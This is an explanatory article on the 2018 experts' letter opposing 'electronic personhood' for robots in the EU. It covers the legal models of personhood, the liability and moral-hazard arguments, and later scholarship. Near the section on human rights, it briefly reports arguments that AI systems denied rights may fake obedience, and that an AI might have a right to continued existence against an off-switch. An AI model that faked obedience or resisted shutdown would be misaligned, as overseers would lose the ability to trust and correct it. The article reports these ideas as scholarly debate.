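# The 2018 open letter against electronic personhood for robots in the European Union

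## The Parliament's 2017 proposal, and who wrote and signed the letter against it

In an open letter dated 5 April 2018 and made public on 12 April, more than 150 European specialists in robotics, artificial intelligence, law, medicine and ethics asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, not to make robots legal persons. They were objecting to paragraph 59(f) of a resolution on robotics that the European Parliament, the EU's elected assembly, had adopted on 16 February 2017. There, Parliament listed "electronic persons" among the possible ways to compensate people harmed by autonomous robots.

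### Persons and liability in law

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which allows the holder to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Every human being has it, and lawyers call human beings natural persons. A legal person is a non-human holder of rights and duties, usually a company, which acts through human representatives. *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) traced the idea of non-human legal persons to the thirteenth century, when Pope Innocent IV granted personhood to monasteries. A robot has no legal personality. It is property, so anyone it hurts has to claim against a human being or a company.

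The difficulty depends on the liability rule. If a delivery robot knocks down a cyclist, an ordinary fault rule requires her to prove that somebody, perhaps the owner or the programmer, was careless. Under strict liability, she must prove only that she was injured and that the robot caused the injury, and the defendant pays even if he was careful. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which was in force throughout this dispute, the producer also pays without proof of fault, but the cyclist must prove that the robot had a defect and that the defect caused her injury.

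### What Parliament asked for

Parliament worried that robots which learn would fall outside all of these rules, and gave its reasons in the recitals, the lettered clauses that open its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Members argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the less anyone can regard it as a simple tool in the hands of its maker, owner or user (recital AB). They accepted that existing law works where the victim can trace the robot's act to a human who could have foreseen and avoided it, and that product liability applies to robots too (recitals AD and AE). But once a robot makes its own decisions, they said, the traditional rules "would not make it possible to identify the party responsible for providing compensation" (recital AF). They had the same worry about contracts, since some machines can choose a counterparty and negotiate terms (recital AG). They also thought the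 1985 directive covered only manufacturing defects (recitals AH and AI). The cyclist's robot may have left the factory without a defect and learned its dangerous behaviour on the street.

Members weakened this case in recital AD by conceding that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. Strict liability does not depend on anyone's foresight, so the gap they described lies in the fault rules and in the directive's defect test. A legislature could close it without creating a new kind of person. The case also relies heavily on the idea of autonomy, which Parliament defined as the ability to take and carry out decisions "independently of external control or influence". RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a post from a research group at Utrecht University, objected that somebody has to build the robot first.

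In paragraph 59 Parliament called on the Commission, when it assessed the impact of a future law, to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions". Six examples followed:

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain robots, which producers or owners would buy, as motorists do for cars;
- (b) a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covers;
- (c) limited liability for makers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance;
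- (d) a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot, and between a single fee and regular contributions;
- (e) a registration number that links each robot to its fund in an EU register;
- (f) a legal status for the robots themselves.

The later dispute centred on the wording of the last item. Parliament wrote that the law might "in the long run" give robots "a specific legal status", under which the most advanced autonomous machines, if no others, could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It also suggested, more loosely, "possibly applying electronic personality to cases where robots make autonomous decisions" or otherwise deal independently with third parties. Three paragraphs earlier, in paragraph 56, members had stated that for the present "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

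Parliament's 2017 resolution did not bind the Commission. Parliament cannot propose EU legislation. It can ask the Commission for a proposal under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, but the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons.

Sources disagree on the size of the majority for the resolution. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an entry in its legislative observatory database, lists 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions. *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*, a news report from the time by Agence Europe, gives 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. The totals also differ (609 and 604), so the discrepancy is not just a matter of the same votes being categorised differently. On either count, about three in four of those who voted for or against the resolution supported it. *Europa, dividida sobre los derechos de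 los robots* (Rius, 2018) reports that 285 members voted against paragraph 59(f), at least twice as many as opposed the resolution as a whole.

### From the draft to the adopted text

Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats group, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through Parliament. Her first version, the European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), went much further than the text Parliament adopted.

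| Point | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What an electronic person has | "specific rights and obligations", including the duty to make good damage | the duty to make good damage; no mention of rights |
| When | no time given | "in the long run" |
| Effect of greater robot autonomy | lower responsibility for other parties | greater responsibility for the robot's trainer |
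| General liability rule | strict liability | the Commission to choose between strict liability and a risk-management approach |
| Compensation fund | pays victims, and may also take in investments, donations and payments to robots for their services | pays victims |

The third row shows a reversal. Under the draft, human responsibility would have shrunk as robots became more capable, whereas under the adopted text a trainer's share grows. The edit in the last row removed the half of the sentence in which robots receive money. This left adopted paragraph 59(b) incomplete, with a fund that would "not only serve the purpose of guaranteeing compensation" and no "but also" clause. Delvaux had also written in the draft that it was becoming "more and more urgent" to settle whether robots should possess a legal status, and that passage was also cut.

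Much of this rewriting happened in the legal affairs committee. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the committee's version of January 2017, already had the new wording on trainers, the liability rule and the fund, as well as the sentence that keeps responsibility with humans. Fortune (2016) reported an early objection from industry: VDMA, the German engineering association whose members include Siemens and the robot maker Kuka, found the draft proposals too complicated and too early. The bitterest argument in the full chamber was about jobs. Delvaux complained in the European Parliament's press release that a coalition of the right had refused to consider what robots might do to the labour market.

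The English version of 59(f) has "a specific legal status", but the provisional French version, the European Parliament's *Règles de droit civil sur la robotique* (2017), has "une personnalité juridique spécifique", a specific legal personality. A status could in principle be something less than personality, such as an entry in a register with certain consequences attached, but the French wording rules that out. The difference should not be overstated, since the English text also speaks of "electronic persons" and "electronic personality". Still, the letter's organiser was a French lawyer, and a reader of the French text would have found a blunter proposal.

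### Who wrote the letter and who signed it

Nathalie Nevejans lectured in law at the University of Artois in northern France and sat on the ethics committee of the CNRS, the French national research centre. In 2016 she wrote a study of Delvaux's draft resolution for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee and advised against legal personality for robots. The Parliament's policy department issued the study. In early 2017 she published a 1,232-page treatise on the law and ethics of civil robotics.

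She wrote the letter in March 2018, according to RENFORCE Blog, while the Commission was preparing its first communication on a strategy for AI and robotics. In her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans (2018) warned colleagues that the communication "could include a legal personality for autonomous robots", with legislation to follow. She said her letter was modelled on Elon Musk's, presumably the 2017 appeal to the United Nations about autonomous weapons, signed by Musk and other industry leaders. She wrote that more than 100 people had already signed her letter and that others could add their names on a website, where a moderator checked entries before they appeared.

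The signatories addressed the letter to the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, and to other EU leaders responsible for the subject. Cuddy (2018) reported in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* that they called the creation of an electronic person "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and considered Parliament's picture of robots "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements". They argued that no existing model of legal personality would suit a robot. They still wanted EU rules for robotics and AI, provided the rules encouraged innovation and took account of social, psychological and ethical effects.

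Delcker reported that the letter had 156 signatories from 14 European countries at its release, including computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* adds health specialists and political leaders to the list. The best-known signatory in the press coverage was Noel Sharkey, emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield and a co-founder of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics. GoTech Awards' *Calls to halt 'electronic personhood' for robots* (2018) names another British signatory, Sanja Dogramadzi of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Organisations could also sign, and Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, did so through its president, Elpida Vamvaka.

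The number of signatories kept rising after the letter was published. Hansens gave 162 in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, a report on Delvaux's press release of 13 April. Rius wrote of more than 200 on 17 April. UP' Magazine counted 220, including doctoral students as well as professors. By 8 June, RENFORCE Blog put the figure at 257, about a hundred more than when the letter was released.

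These figures show how many people Nevejans could persuade. They are not a survey of expert opinion, because people who disagreed had nowhere to register it. The signatories also held different views of robots. Jordi Vallverdú, who works on the philosophy of computing at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, told Rius that he was not against rights for robots, because his professional ambition was to build machines with consciousness and emotions. He signed because he thought the motive behind this proposal was economic. He said other signatories rejected rights for machines because they defended human supremacy. Both camps judged that personality for the robots of 2018, or of the following ten years, was premature and a trick. The signatory who wrote the Utrecht post had still narrower grounds, having concluded after a seminar in May that 59(f) "should have been more cautiously drafted".

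### Delvaux's reply

Delvaux answered on 13 April, the day after the letter became public. In a press release that Hansens summarised, she said Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights. She said it had not called for a legal status either, but had only asked the Commission to study what such a status would imply. She accused the experts of having read only part of her report, and was especially surprised because some of them had contributed to the work behind it. She preferred a risk-based approach, under which the person best placed to prevent a risk is liable for the damage.

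The text supports her on the central point. Paragraph 59 is a request to examine options, and 59(f) is the last of six, hedged with "in the long run", "could" and "possibly". The annex, where Parliament set out what it wanted in the directive it was requesting, is stronger evidence. Its recommendations on civil liability include an insurance scheme and a fund to back it up, but electronic persons do not appear. Nevejans had told potential signatories that the resolution proposed "the adoption of the legal personality of robots" as a possible remedy. This overstates the proposal, although she included the full wording of 59(f) below her signature.

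It is harder to accuse Nevejans of partial reading, because she had studied the draft for Delvaux's committee. Her work on the draft may also explain why the letter expresses so much concern about rights. The draft had offered robots "specific rights", and the adopted text dropped the phrase without saying how a robot could pay compensation if it had no right to own anything.

Delvaux's account of her own preference needs qualifying, because she made strict liability the rule in her 2016 draft. Hansens located the risk-based approach in paragraph 53, but in that paragraph Parliament left the Commission to choose between that approach and strict liability.

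Delvaux's reply also did not rebut the letter's main objection to electronic personhood. Parliament had asked the Commission to consider the option, so it was reasonable for the signatories to urge the Commission to reject it. That same week, Delvaux told Delcker that she had raised the idea mainly to start a public debate, and that Parliament might yet conclude "that it is not a good idea".

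## Can a robot fit any existing model of legal person?

The signatories' legal objection was that a robot's legal status could not follow any of three existing models: the human being, the company or the trust. They gave reasons for ruling out each one.

The letter's first two rejections, which Gizmodo quoted in the original English, concern the natural person and the company. The signatories wrote that "a legal status for a robot can't derive from the Natural Person model" because the robot would then hold human rights, such as the rights to dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship. In their view, this would contradict the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the EU's institutions, and the European Convention on Human Rights. They also rejected the company model, which they called the "Legal Entity model", because it "implies the existence of human persons" who represent and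 run the company, and they said a robot has no such people behind it.

The third model the letter rejects is the trust, in which a trustee holds and manages property for a purpose or for someone else's benefit. The signatories objected that trusts are extremely complex, require specialised skills and would not settle who is liable, and that a human trustee would still have to manage the robot. UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* gives this passage in an English translation from French, which is reliable for the substance but not the exact wording.

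The phrase "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", which Cuddy attributed to the letter, does not appear in the text that UP' Magazine printed. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) credits the letter with a remark, from a 2017 UNESCO report, that calling machines persons is "highly counter-intuitive", but the magazine's text lacks that too. The letter's website may have carried more than the letter, or several versions may have circulated, but the argument does not depend on either phrase.

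### Nevejans's dilemma

The letter's organiser had made the argument more fully two years earlier, in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016). She accepted that Parliament's draft aimed to make robots liable for what they did and did not rest on any claim that they were conscious. Human beings have legal personality because they are human, she wrote, while a company has it by a legal fiction that works only because a human acts on the company's behalf. This leaves open who would act for a robot.

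If a human acted for the robot, the electronic person would be a fictional construct like a company, and Nevejans thought it absurd to build such a sophisticated mechanism for "such a pointless result". If no human did, the robot would have to take part in legal life by itself. She asked how "a carcass devoid of consciousness, feelings, thoughts or its own will" could do that, and thought it would be impossible for a long time to come.

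The letter splits this dilemma between two of its objections. It rejects the company model because no human would act for the robot, and the trust model because a human would. Read separately, these objections seem to contradict each other, but the 2016 study shows how they were meant to fit together. The dilemma is also a better argument than the letter's list of three models, because it covers every case, while the list could miss a fourth model.

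The argument is weakest in calling a robot's personality "pointless". Companies also have humans behind them, yet their legal personality is useful because it separates the firm's assets from its owners', lets the firm outlive them and gives creditors one defendant to sue. Nevejans therefore had to show that personality for robots would not be similarly useful. She argued that insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would serve victims far better. That is a practical claim about liability, which the concept of a person does not settle.

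She also worried about the rights that the draft still offered robots. She asked whether a robot sent into a hostile environment could refuse to cross a dangerous zone, whether a farm robot could demand leave, and whether a care robot could demand a salary before it looked after an elderly person. She doubted that robots could have duties at all, because duty is so closely linked with human morals. This last point is too strong, since a company has a duty to pay its taxes whether or not it has a conscience.

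Her remaining objection was cultural. She argued that creating an electronic person would risk "tearing down the boundaries between man and machine" and would probably reduce humankind to the rank of a machine. She offered no evidence, and monasteries and companies have been called persons for centuries without obviously lowering the status of humans. Robots may be a harder case, because people are more likely to mistake them than companies for beings with feelings. Chesterman (2026) notes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that people attribute emotions and a moral sense to machines with eyes, voices or names.

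### Taking personality apart

Defenders of electronic personhood argue that the parts of legal personality can be granted separately. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for various reasons, especially to solve concrete governance problems. On this view, a society can give an AI system only the parts needed to solve a given problem.

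Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor worked out the legal theory behind such a view in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI* (2022). They treat personality as a link between factual preconditions and legal effects. A child becomes a legal person at birth and a company at registration, and legal effects follow, such as the capacity to own property, make contracts and sue. The concept saves lawmakers from connecting every precondition to every effect separately, but it does not explain why the law groups these cases together. They look for that explanation in the purposes behind legal institutions. If they are right, the definition of a person cannot settle whether a robot should count as one.

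Under the defenders' best design, the case of the delivery robot that knocks down a cyclist would work roughly as follows. A register would identify the robot, and its maker or owner would pay into a fund belonging to it. A human representative, appointed under the statute, would receive the cyclist's claim and answer it in court. The robot would have a duty to pay damages and the capacity to own the money it pays with, but no right to dignity, wages or citizenship.

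Every part of this design has a precedent. Pagallo (2018) points out in *Apples, oranges, robots* that most EU companies have no privacy or political rights of their own, and the extent of their personality varies from one legal system to another. New Zealand has made the Whanganui River a legal person and protects it through human guardians. The river is the more damaging precedent for the signatories, because nobody represented it until the law appointed somebody. The signatories say that a robot has no humans behind it to represent it. That was the law in 2018, and a legislature could change it in one clause.

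Defenders who answer that a human can represent the robot, however, accept the first half of Nevejans's dilemma and must explain what the robot's personality adds. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Pasquale, Birhane and van Dijk, 2024) accepts the comparison with companies but treats it as a reason to oppose robot rights. It considers corporate rights the best analogy to robot rights, and argues that their main effect has been to weaken workers, consumers and voters.

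### Would a robot's rights violate human rights?

The first of the letter's three rejections in 2018 was aimed at treating robots as human beings, which nobody in Parliament had proposed. The closest Parliament had come was a recital in the 2016 draft on whether robots should count as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, and the adopted text dropped that list. Nevejans had herself described the aim as operational.

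The natural-person model has found advocates since the letter. *Against Coercion* (2026) calls for AI systems to be granted legal personhood and recognised as "natural agents" with corresponding rights, including a right to modify themselves. It argues on safety grounds that systems required to serve human values, but denied the right to apply those values to themselves, will have an incentive to fake obedience. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) also starts from the danger of conflict between humans and AI, but it proposes only a few private-law rights, which would put an AI's legal status much closer to a company's than to a human being's.

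The signatories claimed that giving robots the status of natural persons would breach European human rights law. They listed pay and citizenship among the rights robots would gain, but the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees neither. Some Convention rights also apply to non-humans. The Convention's first protocol protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", and companies regularly rely on it in court. Extending a Convention right to a non-human is therefore not in itself a breach. The signatories' argument is stronger on dignity, which the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights expressly calls human.

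James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo that the letter's argument was "circular and nonsensical" because it amounted to saying that human rights for a robot would violate human rights. If the signatories meant that existing law reserves rights for humans, he said, they were right about the law, but racist laws were once in force too. If they meant that robot rights might conflict with human rights, he said, "that is true of all rights".

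The signatories' argument is not circular if it is read as a statement about the law in force, because the Commission cannot lawfully propose legislation that contradicts the Charter, whatever the Charter's merits. But this reply does not answer Hughes's moral point. It also assumes that robot personhood would contradict the Charter, which the signatories asserted without naming an article.

A better reply starts from the conflict of rights. The Utrecht signatory who wrote the RENFORCE Blog post read the letter as partly concerned with the restrictions that robot rights might place on natural persons. Hughes is correct that rights always collide, and courts deal with this by weighing what each holder stands to lose. But he conceded that current robots have no moral standing. A robot of 2018 had nothing to lose, so restricting a human for its sake would have burdened that person without benefiting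 anyone. The problem grows with the number of robots, and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute warned in the same article that manufacturers can mass-produce them, which calls for great care with entitlements such as the vote.

This reply holds only while robots lack moral standing, and the signatories set no time limit. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, ask whether US law would still permit a compulsory off-switch for an AI system that was a natural person with a right to continued existence. They conclude that it would in almost every case relevant to safety, provided the switch suspends the system reversibly and stores its state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. On their account, the conflict between this right and safety is manageable, but humans would give something up.

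### Companies without humans

The objection based on the company model is that a company needs people to direct it. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, had already described a way around this in 2014, using the limited liability company, a US business form whose members can arrange almost everything by private agreement. A founder sets up the company as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a piece of software decides, and then resigns. The company still exists, owns property and makes contracts, but it has no human members. The uniform US statute dissolves such a company after ninety days without members, but Bayern read that as a default rule that the agreement could override.

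Lynn LoPucki extended the idea to other business forms in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He considered this dangerous because criminals could use such companies, and he doubted that governments would stop them. States compete for incorporations, so a founder can incorporate wherever the rules are loosest.

If Bayern's reading is right, the signatories were wrong to treat human direction as part of what a company is. Some legislatures require it, and others may have left the requirement out by accident. European legislatures mostly require it, so the signatories' description was accurate for the legal systems they knew best. German law, for example, requires the managing director of an ordinary private company to be a natural person, and British law requires at least one director to be a natural person.

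Under Bayern's device, only the company is a legal person, and the software that controls it remains a thing. Pagallo quotes the more careful formulation that an AI system might "inhabit" a company and so gain "some of the incidents of legal personality". That is enough to refute the claim that a company must have humans behind it, but it does not show that a robot can itself be a legal person. It also makes a special status for robots look less necessary, because anyone who wants the effect could try to get it from ordinary company law.

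Argentina has come closest to legislating for this. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reported that President Javier Milei had submitted a bill in May to create a category of company operated by AI. Despite the headline, a "non-human corporation" would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). In late September, experts in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called the bill an unprecedented leap into the void.

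### Do three models exhaust the options?

In recital AC of its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked whether robots fit the existing legal categories or need a new one. Showing that robots fit none of the existing models does not establish whether they need a new category. Some signatories recognised this limit. Homo Digitalis summarised the letter as rejecting a robot personality based on any existing system of law, and the Utrecht post includes a similar qualification. Yet in UP' Magazine's version, the signatories call legal personality inappropriate whatever the status envisaged, a broader claim than their three reasons support.

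Pagallo, a law professor at Turin, published the most direct academic reply later in 2018. He called the letter's list of models "incomplete" and argued that a robot might be a legal person with rights and duties of its own, an accountable agent that can create rights and obligations in contracts and business without being a person, or a source of damage for which someone else is responsible. He thought that both Parliament and its critics had confused the first two, and that it was unclear which one Parliament meant by "electronic persons". He noted that the European Union itself acted in law for almost two decades before it had legal personality.

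Pagallo's main historical example was the *peculium* of Roman law. A slave was a thing and could own nothing, but the head of the household could set aside a sum for him to trade with. This gave some protection to people who dealt with the slave, and it kept his bad bargains from ruining the master. Pagallo also mentioned registries and insurance policies. He wanted to test such schemes empirically, as Japan has done in special zones for robotics, including one set up in Tsukuba in 2011.

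This reply weakens the letter less than it appears to. Registries and insurance are not kinds of legal personality, and the *peculium* was useful precisely because the slave had no legal personality. Nevejans had recommended insurance herself. Pagallo also agreed with the signatories in rejecting full personality for the robots of the day, an idea he called nonsense. But he showed that rejecting personality leaves open whether a robot may conclude contracts on someone's behalf, and how the law should hold it accountable if it does.

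Jan-Erik Schirmer's proposal is a more serious test, because it lies between person and thing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Personality* (2020), he applied the German doctrine of *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity, under which something can be a legal subject for some purposes only. For example, full legal capacity begins at birth under German law, but an unborn child can inherit if it is later born alive. Schirmer thought AI systems function as sophisticated servants and should have only the capacities this role requires. A system could then make a contract for its user, and the user would be liable for its mistakes much as an employer is for an employee's. He wanted the legislature, not the courts, to make the change.

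Partial capacity avoids all three of the signatories' objections because it brings no human rights, keeps a human in charge and needs no legal trust. But the human user, rather than Schirmer's robot servant, would be "responsible for making good any damage", which removes the feature that made paragraph 59(f) controversial. Proposals that come closer to satisfying the signatories look less like the electronic person that Parliament described.

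### The argument in 2026

Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, restated the sceptical case in January 2026 but dropped the claim that personhood for AI systems is impossible. He argues that most legal systems could grant it, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. He still rejects the comparison with companies, because a company is a collection of humans whose decisions can be traced back to people, while an AI system is an artefact that even its makers may not understand. But his own examples of legal persons include Indian temples and the ecosystem of Ecuador, which are not collections of humans either. His objection rests mainly on accountability. He lists several options for the future, including an "agency status" that would let systems act for humans but never in their own name, which is close to Schirmer's servant.

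Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, keep the human and company models apart throughout. They trace the distinction to Pope Innocent IV's commentary of 1250, which emphasised that a monastery, having no soul, held rights of a different kind from a human being's. For natural-type personhood they require a unified, lasting consciousness that can have good and bad experiences. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all, and that even a conscious AI system would have the wrong kind of consciousness, partly because today's systems increasingly operate as swarms with no single enduring subject. Their test avoids the circularity Hughes complained of because it does not mention being human. Hoel wrote in December that it would be wrong to rule out AI personhood merely because a system runs on silicon.

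Hoel and Aguirre fear that a robot fits the company model too easily, whereas the 2018 letter argued that it could not fit. They report that Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, is exploring an entity similar to a single-member limited liability company that an AI agent would run entirely. They expect almost any grant of rights to lead to further grants until humans lose power. The growth of corporate rights over centuries makes this prediction plausible but does not prove it. One of their remedies is a legal requirement that natural persons control AI systems, which the letter's signatories had assumed company law already contained.

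## Would electronic personhood let manufacturers escape liability?

The letter's leading signatories told the press that manufacturers would use electronic personhood to escape liability. Nevejans told Delcker that "we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers", and Noel Sharkey called Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Gizmodo presented the same fear as one of the main reasons for the letter.

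The letter, as printed by UP Magazine, instead attacks the premise behind paragraph 59(f), the "erroneous assertion" that liability for a robot's damage would be impossible to prove. The signatories blame this error on an inflated view of what the best robots can do and a shallow understanding of self-learning. If victims can prove liability under ordinary law, there is no need to make the robot itself owe compensation. Neither the printed text nor the English passages in Gizmodo claim that manufacturers would escape liability, and Nevejans's call for signatures, which a Lyon trade fair posted as *AI and Robotics* (Nevejans, 2018), does not mention manufacturers. The closest the signatories come to such a claim is their demand that EU law put the protection of robot users and third parties first.

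Either argument could fail without the other. The letter's argument depends on whether people can trace a robot's harm to a human or a company, which may change as machines improve. The argument in the press depends on incentives, so it could hold even if robots never improved.

The evidence is mixed for Sharkey's other claim, about manufacturers' motives. Delcker found "some manufacturers and their affiliates" among the supporters of legal personality, but the German engineering association VDMA had already objected to Delvaux's draft in 2016.

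### How a robot debtor could shield its maker

Under present law, a cyclist injured by a delivery robot can collect damages from the assets of the liable maker or owner. If the law makes the robot liable instead, she can collect only what somebody has put into the robot's fund. The maker also has less reason to prevent the accident, because other people then bear most of the cost.

The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, had warned of this in 2017. It thought legal personality for robots would weaken the preventive effect of liability law and create a moral hazard, a temptation to take risks when others would bear the harm. In a 2020 study for the European Parliament, the Italian private law scholar Andrea Bertolini complained that the committee had not explained its reasoning. A small calculation shows what the reasoning could be.

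Suppose a robot has a 1% chance each year of causing €1,000,000 of harm, and precautions costing €5,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.2%. A producer liable for all the harm expects to pay €10,000 a year in damages without the precautions and €2,000 with them. It takes the precautions because they save it €8,000. If only the robot is liable, and the producer has paid €100,000 into a fund that it loses if there is an accident, the precautions reduce the producer's expected annual loss from €1,000 to €200. The producer will not spend €5,000 to save €800, and if an accident happens, €900,000 of the victim's loss goes uncompensated.

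The precautions are still worthwhile overall, since they reduce the total expected cost from €10,000 to €7,000 a year. But a producer that considers only its own costs will not take them until the fund reaches €625,000, because 0.8% of €625,000 is €5,000.

| Who pays for the €1,000,000 | Producer's yearly saving from precautions | Worth €5,000? | Victim's shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Producer, in full | €8,000 | yes | none |
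| Robot's €100,000 fund only | €800 | no | €900,000 |
| Insurer, same premium for every robot | €0 | no | none |
| Insurer, premium based on risk | €8,000 | yes | none |
| Robot's fund first, producer for the rest | €8,000 | yes | none |

Insurance for the full amount always protects the victim, but it restores the producer's incentive to take precautions only if the premium depends on the risk. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a risk-based premium would be €10,000 without precautions and €2,000 with them. If the owner pays it, the producer still has an incentive, because buyers will pay more for a robot that is cheaper to insure. A general fund with a flat fee, which paragraph 59(d) allowed for, would compensate victims without rewarding anyone for taking care. Risk-based pricing also requires insurers to tell careful producers from careless ones, which is hard when the product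 is new.

The last row fits Nevejans's objection least well. If the robot becomes a person but the producer stays liable for whatever the fund cannot cover, the fund pays first and the producer does not escape liability. Her objection therefore applies only if personality replaces the producer's liability, and the wording of 59(f) leaves open whether it would. Delvaux gave her critics some reason to expect that it would. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry*, she compared electronic personality to the standing of corporations, which can "limit liability".

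According to *Beyond Personhood* (2025), some scholars and policymakers think limited legal standing for AI could deter negligent design. Given these figures, it would do so only if the producer still risked losing its own money.

### Taxi companies and the tin market

The table's first row assumes a producer rich enough to pay €1,000,000. Company law already lets businesses arrange for the company that owes the money to have little of it. Judge Keating, dissenting in the New York case *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), described ten companies that Carlton had organised, each with two taxis and only the $10,000 of insurance per taxi that state law required. The taxis apparently carried mortgages, victims could not seize the valuable operating licences, and the companies' income was continually drained away. A man injured by one of the taxis tried to sue Carlton personally. Keating would have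 let him, but the majority rejected the claim as it stood. In *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), also in New York, the owners had formed 150 such companies, each with two cabs worth $2,300 apiece and a bond that paid at most $5,000 for one person's injuries.

Carlton argued that he had bought all the insurance the law required. Keating answered that legislators had set the minimum so that victims could recover at least a small amount from owners who could afford no more cover, and had never meant it to protect owners whose profits could have paid for better cover. Compulsory robot insurance would invite the same defence, because people can easily end up buying only the legal minimum.

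Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the fullest academic case for the shield argument in 2017, before the letter. They expected people to exploit electronic personality as soon as it existed, by assigning legally risky activities to robots. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a company and hold the people behind it liable, but they rarely do so and need a legal basis. Bryson and her co-authors pointed to the International Tin Council, an organisation through which states tried to control the world tin market. When the price collapsed, the council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states in England and lost, because their contracts were with the council and the judges found no rule that made its members liable.

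They thought a robot could be worse than either precedent. Carlton directed the taxi companies and the member states directed the council, but perhaps nobody would direct a robot after its release. A court can jail a person who has no money, but the threat of jail would not deter a machine. A legislature could require an initial fund, but the money could be withdrawn as easily as it was deposited. Pagallo granted that the argument had strength, though he thought it conflated personality with accountability.

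The taxi cases also weaken the charge against electronic personhood in particular. A robot maker can already try to shift liability to a company that can't pay, by setting up a thinly funded subsidiary and hoping that the courts treat it as legally separate. Electronic personhood would give the maker a second way to do this, and perhaps a cheaper one.

### What the 2017 resolution allowed

Parliament's list of options also included a more direct way to protect manufacturers. Paragraph 59(c) would limit the liability of manufacturers and others who paid into a fund or shared insurance, without creating a new legal person. The signatories quoted 59(f), the option of electronic personhood, but did not mention 59(c), although it explicitly offered manufacturers the kind of protection that Nevejans and Sharkey feared they would get through the robot's legal status.

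In paragraph 52 and again in the annex, however, the European Parliament stated that, except for damage to property, the future law "should in no way restrict the type or the extent of the damages" that victims could recover merely because a non-human agent had caused the harm. Paragraph 59(e) is consistent with this, since it mentions limits on a fund's liability "in case of damage to property". Parliament's principles would therefore allow a cap if the robot in the example burned down a warehouse, but not if it seriously injured a cyclist.

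Paragraph 52 protects victims better than the signatories' press statements suggest, but it has two gaps. It rules out restrictions based only on the harm having a non-human cause, so a legislator might still defend a cap granted in return for payments into a fund. It also protects the size of the award but doesn't ensure that anyone can pay it. A court could comply with paragraph 52 by ordering a robot to pay the cyclist €1,000,000, and she would still collect only €100,000.

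### The case for giving a robot its own fund

Defenders reply that a liable robot with little money to pay damages is better than no liable party at all. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that she expected the present model of holding the manufacturer, the owner or both liable to fail once robots are fully autonomous. She wanted robots to have a personality "like companies have". Advocates whom Delcker did not name suggested compulsory insurance funded by the wealth a robot accumulates during its working life.

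If no human or company is liable, even the €100,000 fund helps the victim a little. But a general compensation fund would pay her just as much without making the robot a person. The robot's earnings do not change this much. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* (Bertolini and Episcopo, 2022) points out that a robot's capital has to come from a person or company behind it unless the robot earns money, and that a fee for its work would amount to a tax on its users.

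Bertolini defends electronic personhood on narrower grounds and rejects Lucchetti's premise. In his 2020 study he argued that there is always a human to hold responsible, whether the person who designed the system to behave unpredictably, chose to use it in the circumstances, or altered or taught it. He still saw practical uses for legal personality. It could give the victim one party to sue when several firms had built, trained and run a system and their shares of responsibility were hard to separate. It could set assets aside for claims, which he considered better for victims than a statutory cap on damages. It could also require people with an interest in a system to register and identify themselves.

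Bertolini and Episcopo concede much of the signatories' case. They write that for liability purposes personality would mainly cap what victims can recover, and that insurance or a simple damages cap could do the same. They still disagree with Bryson and her co-authors' blanket rejection of personality, because a narrowly defined form might suit some systems, such as trading software on capital markets. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), Bertolini recommended holding a single operator strictly liable for harm caused by a high-risk system. That gives the victim one party to sue without creating an electronic person, so personality is no longer necessary for the first of his three uses.

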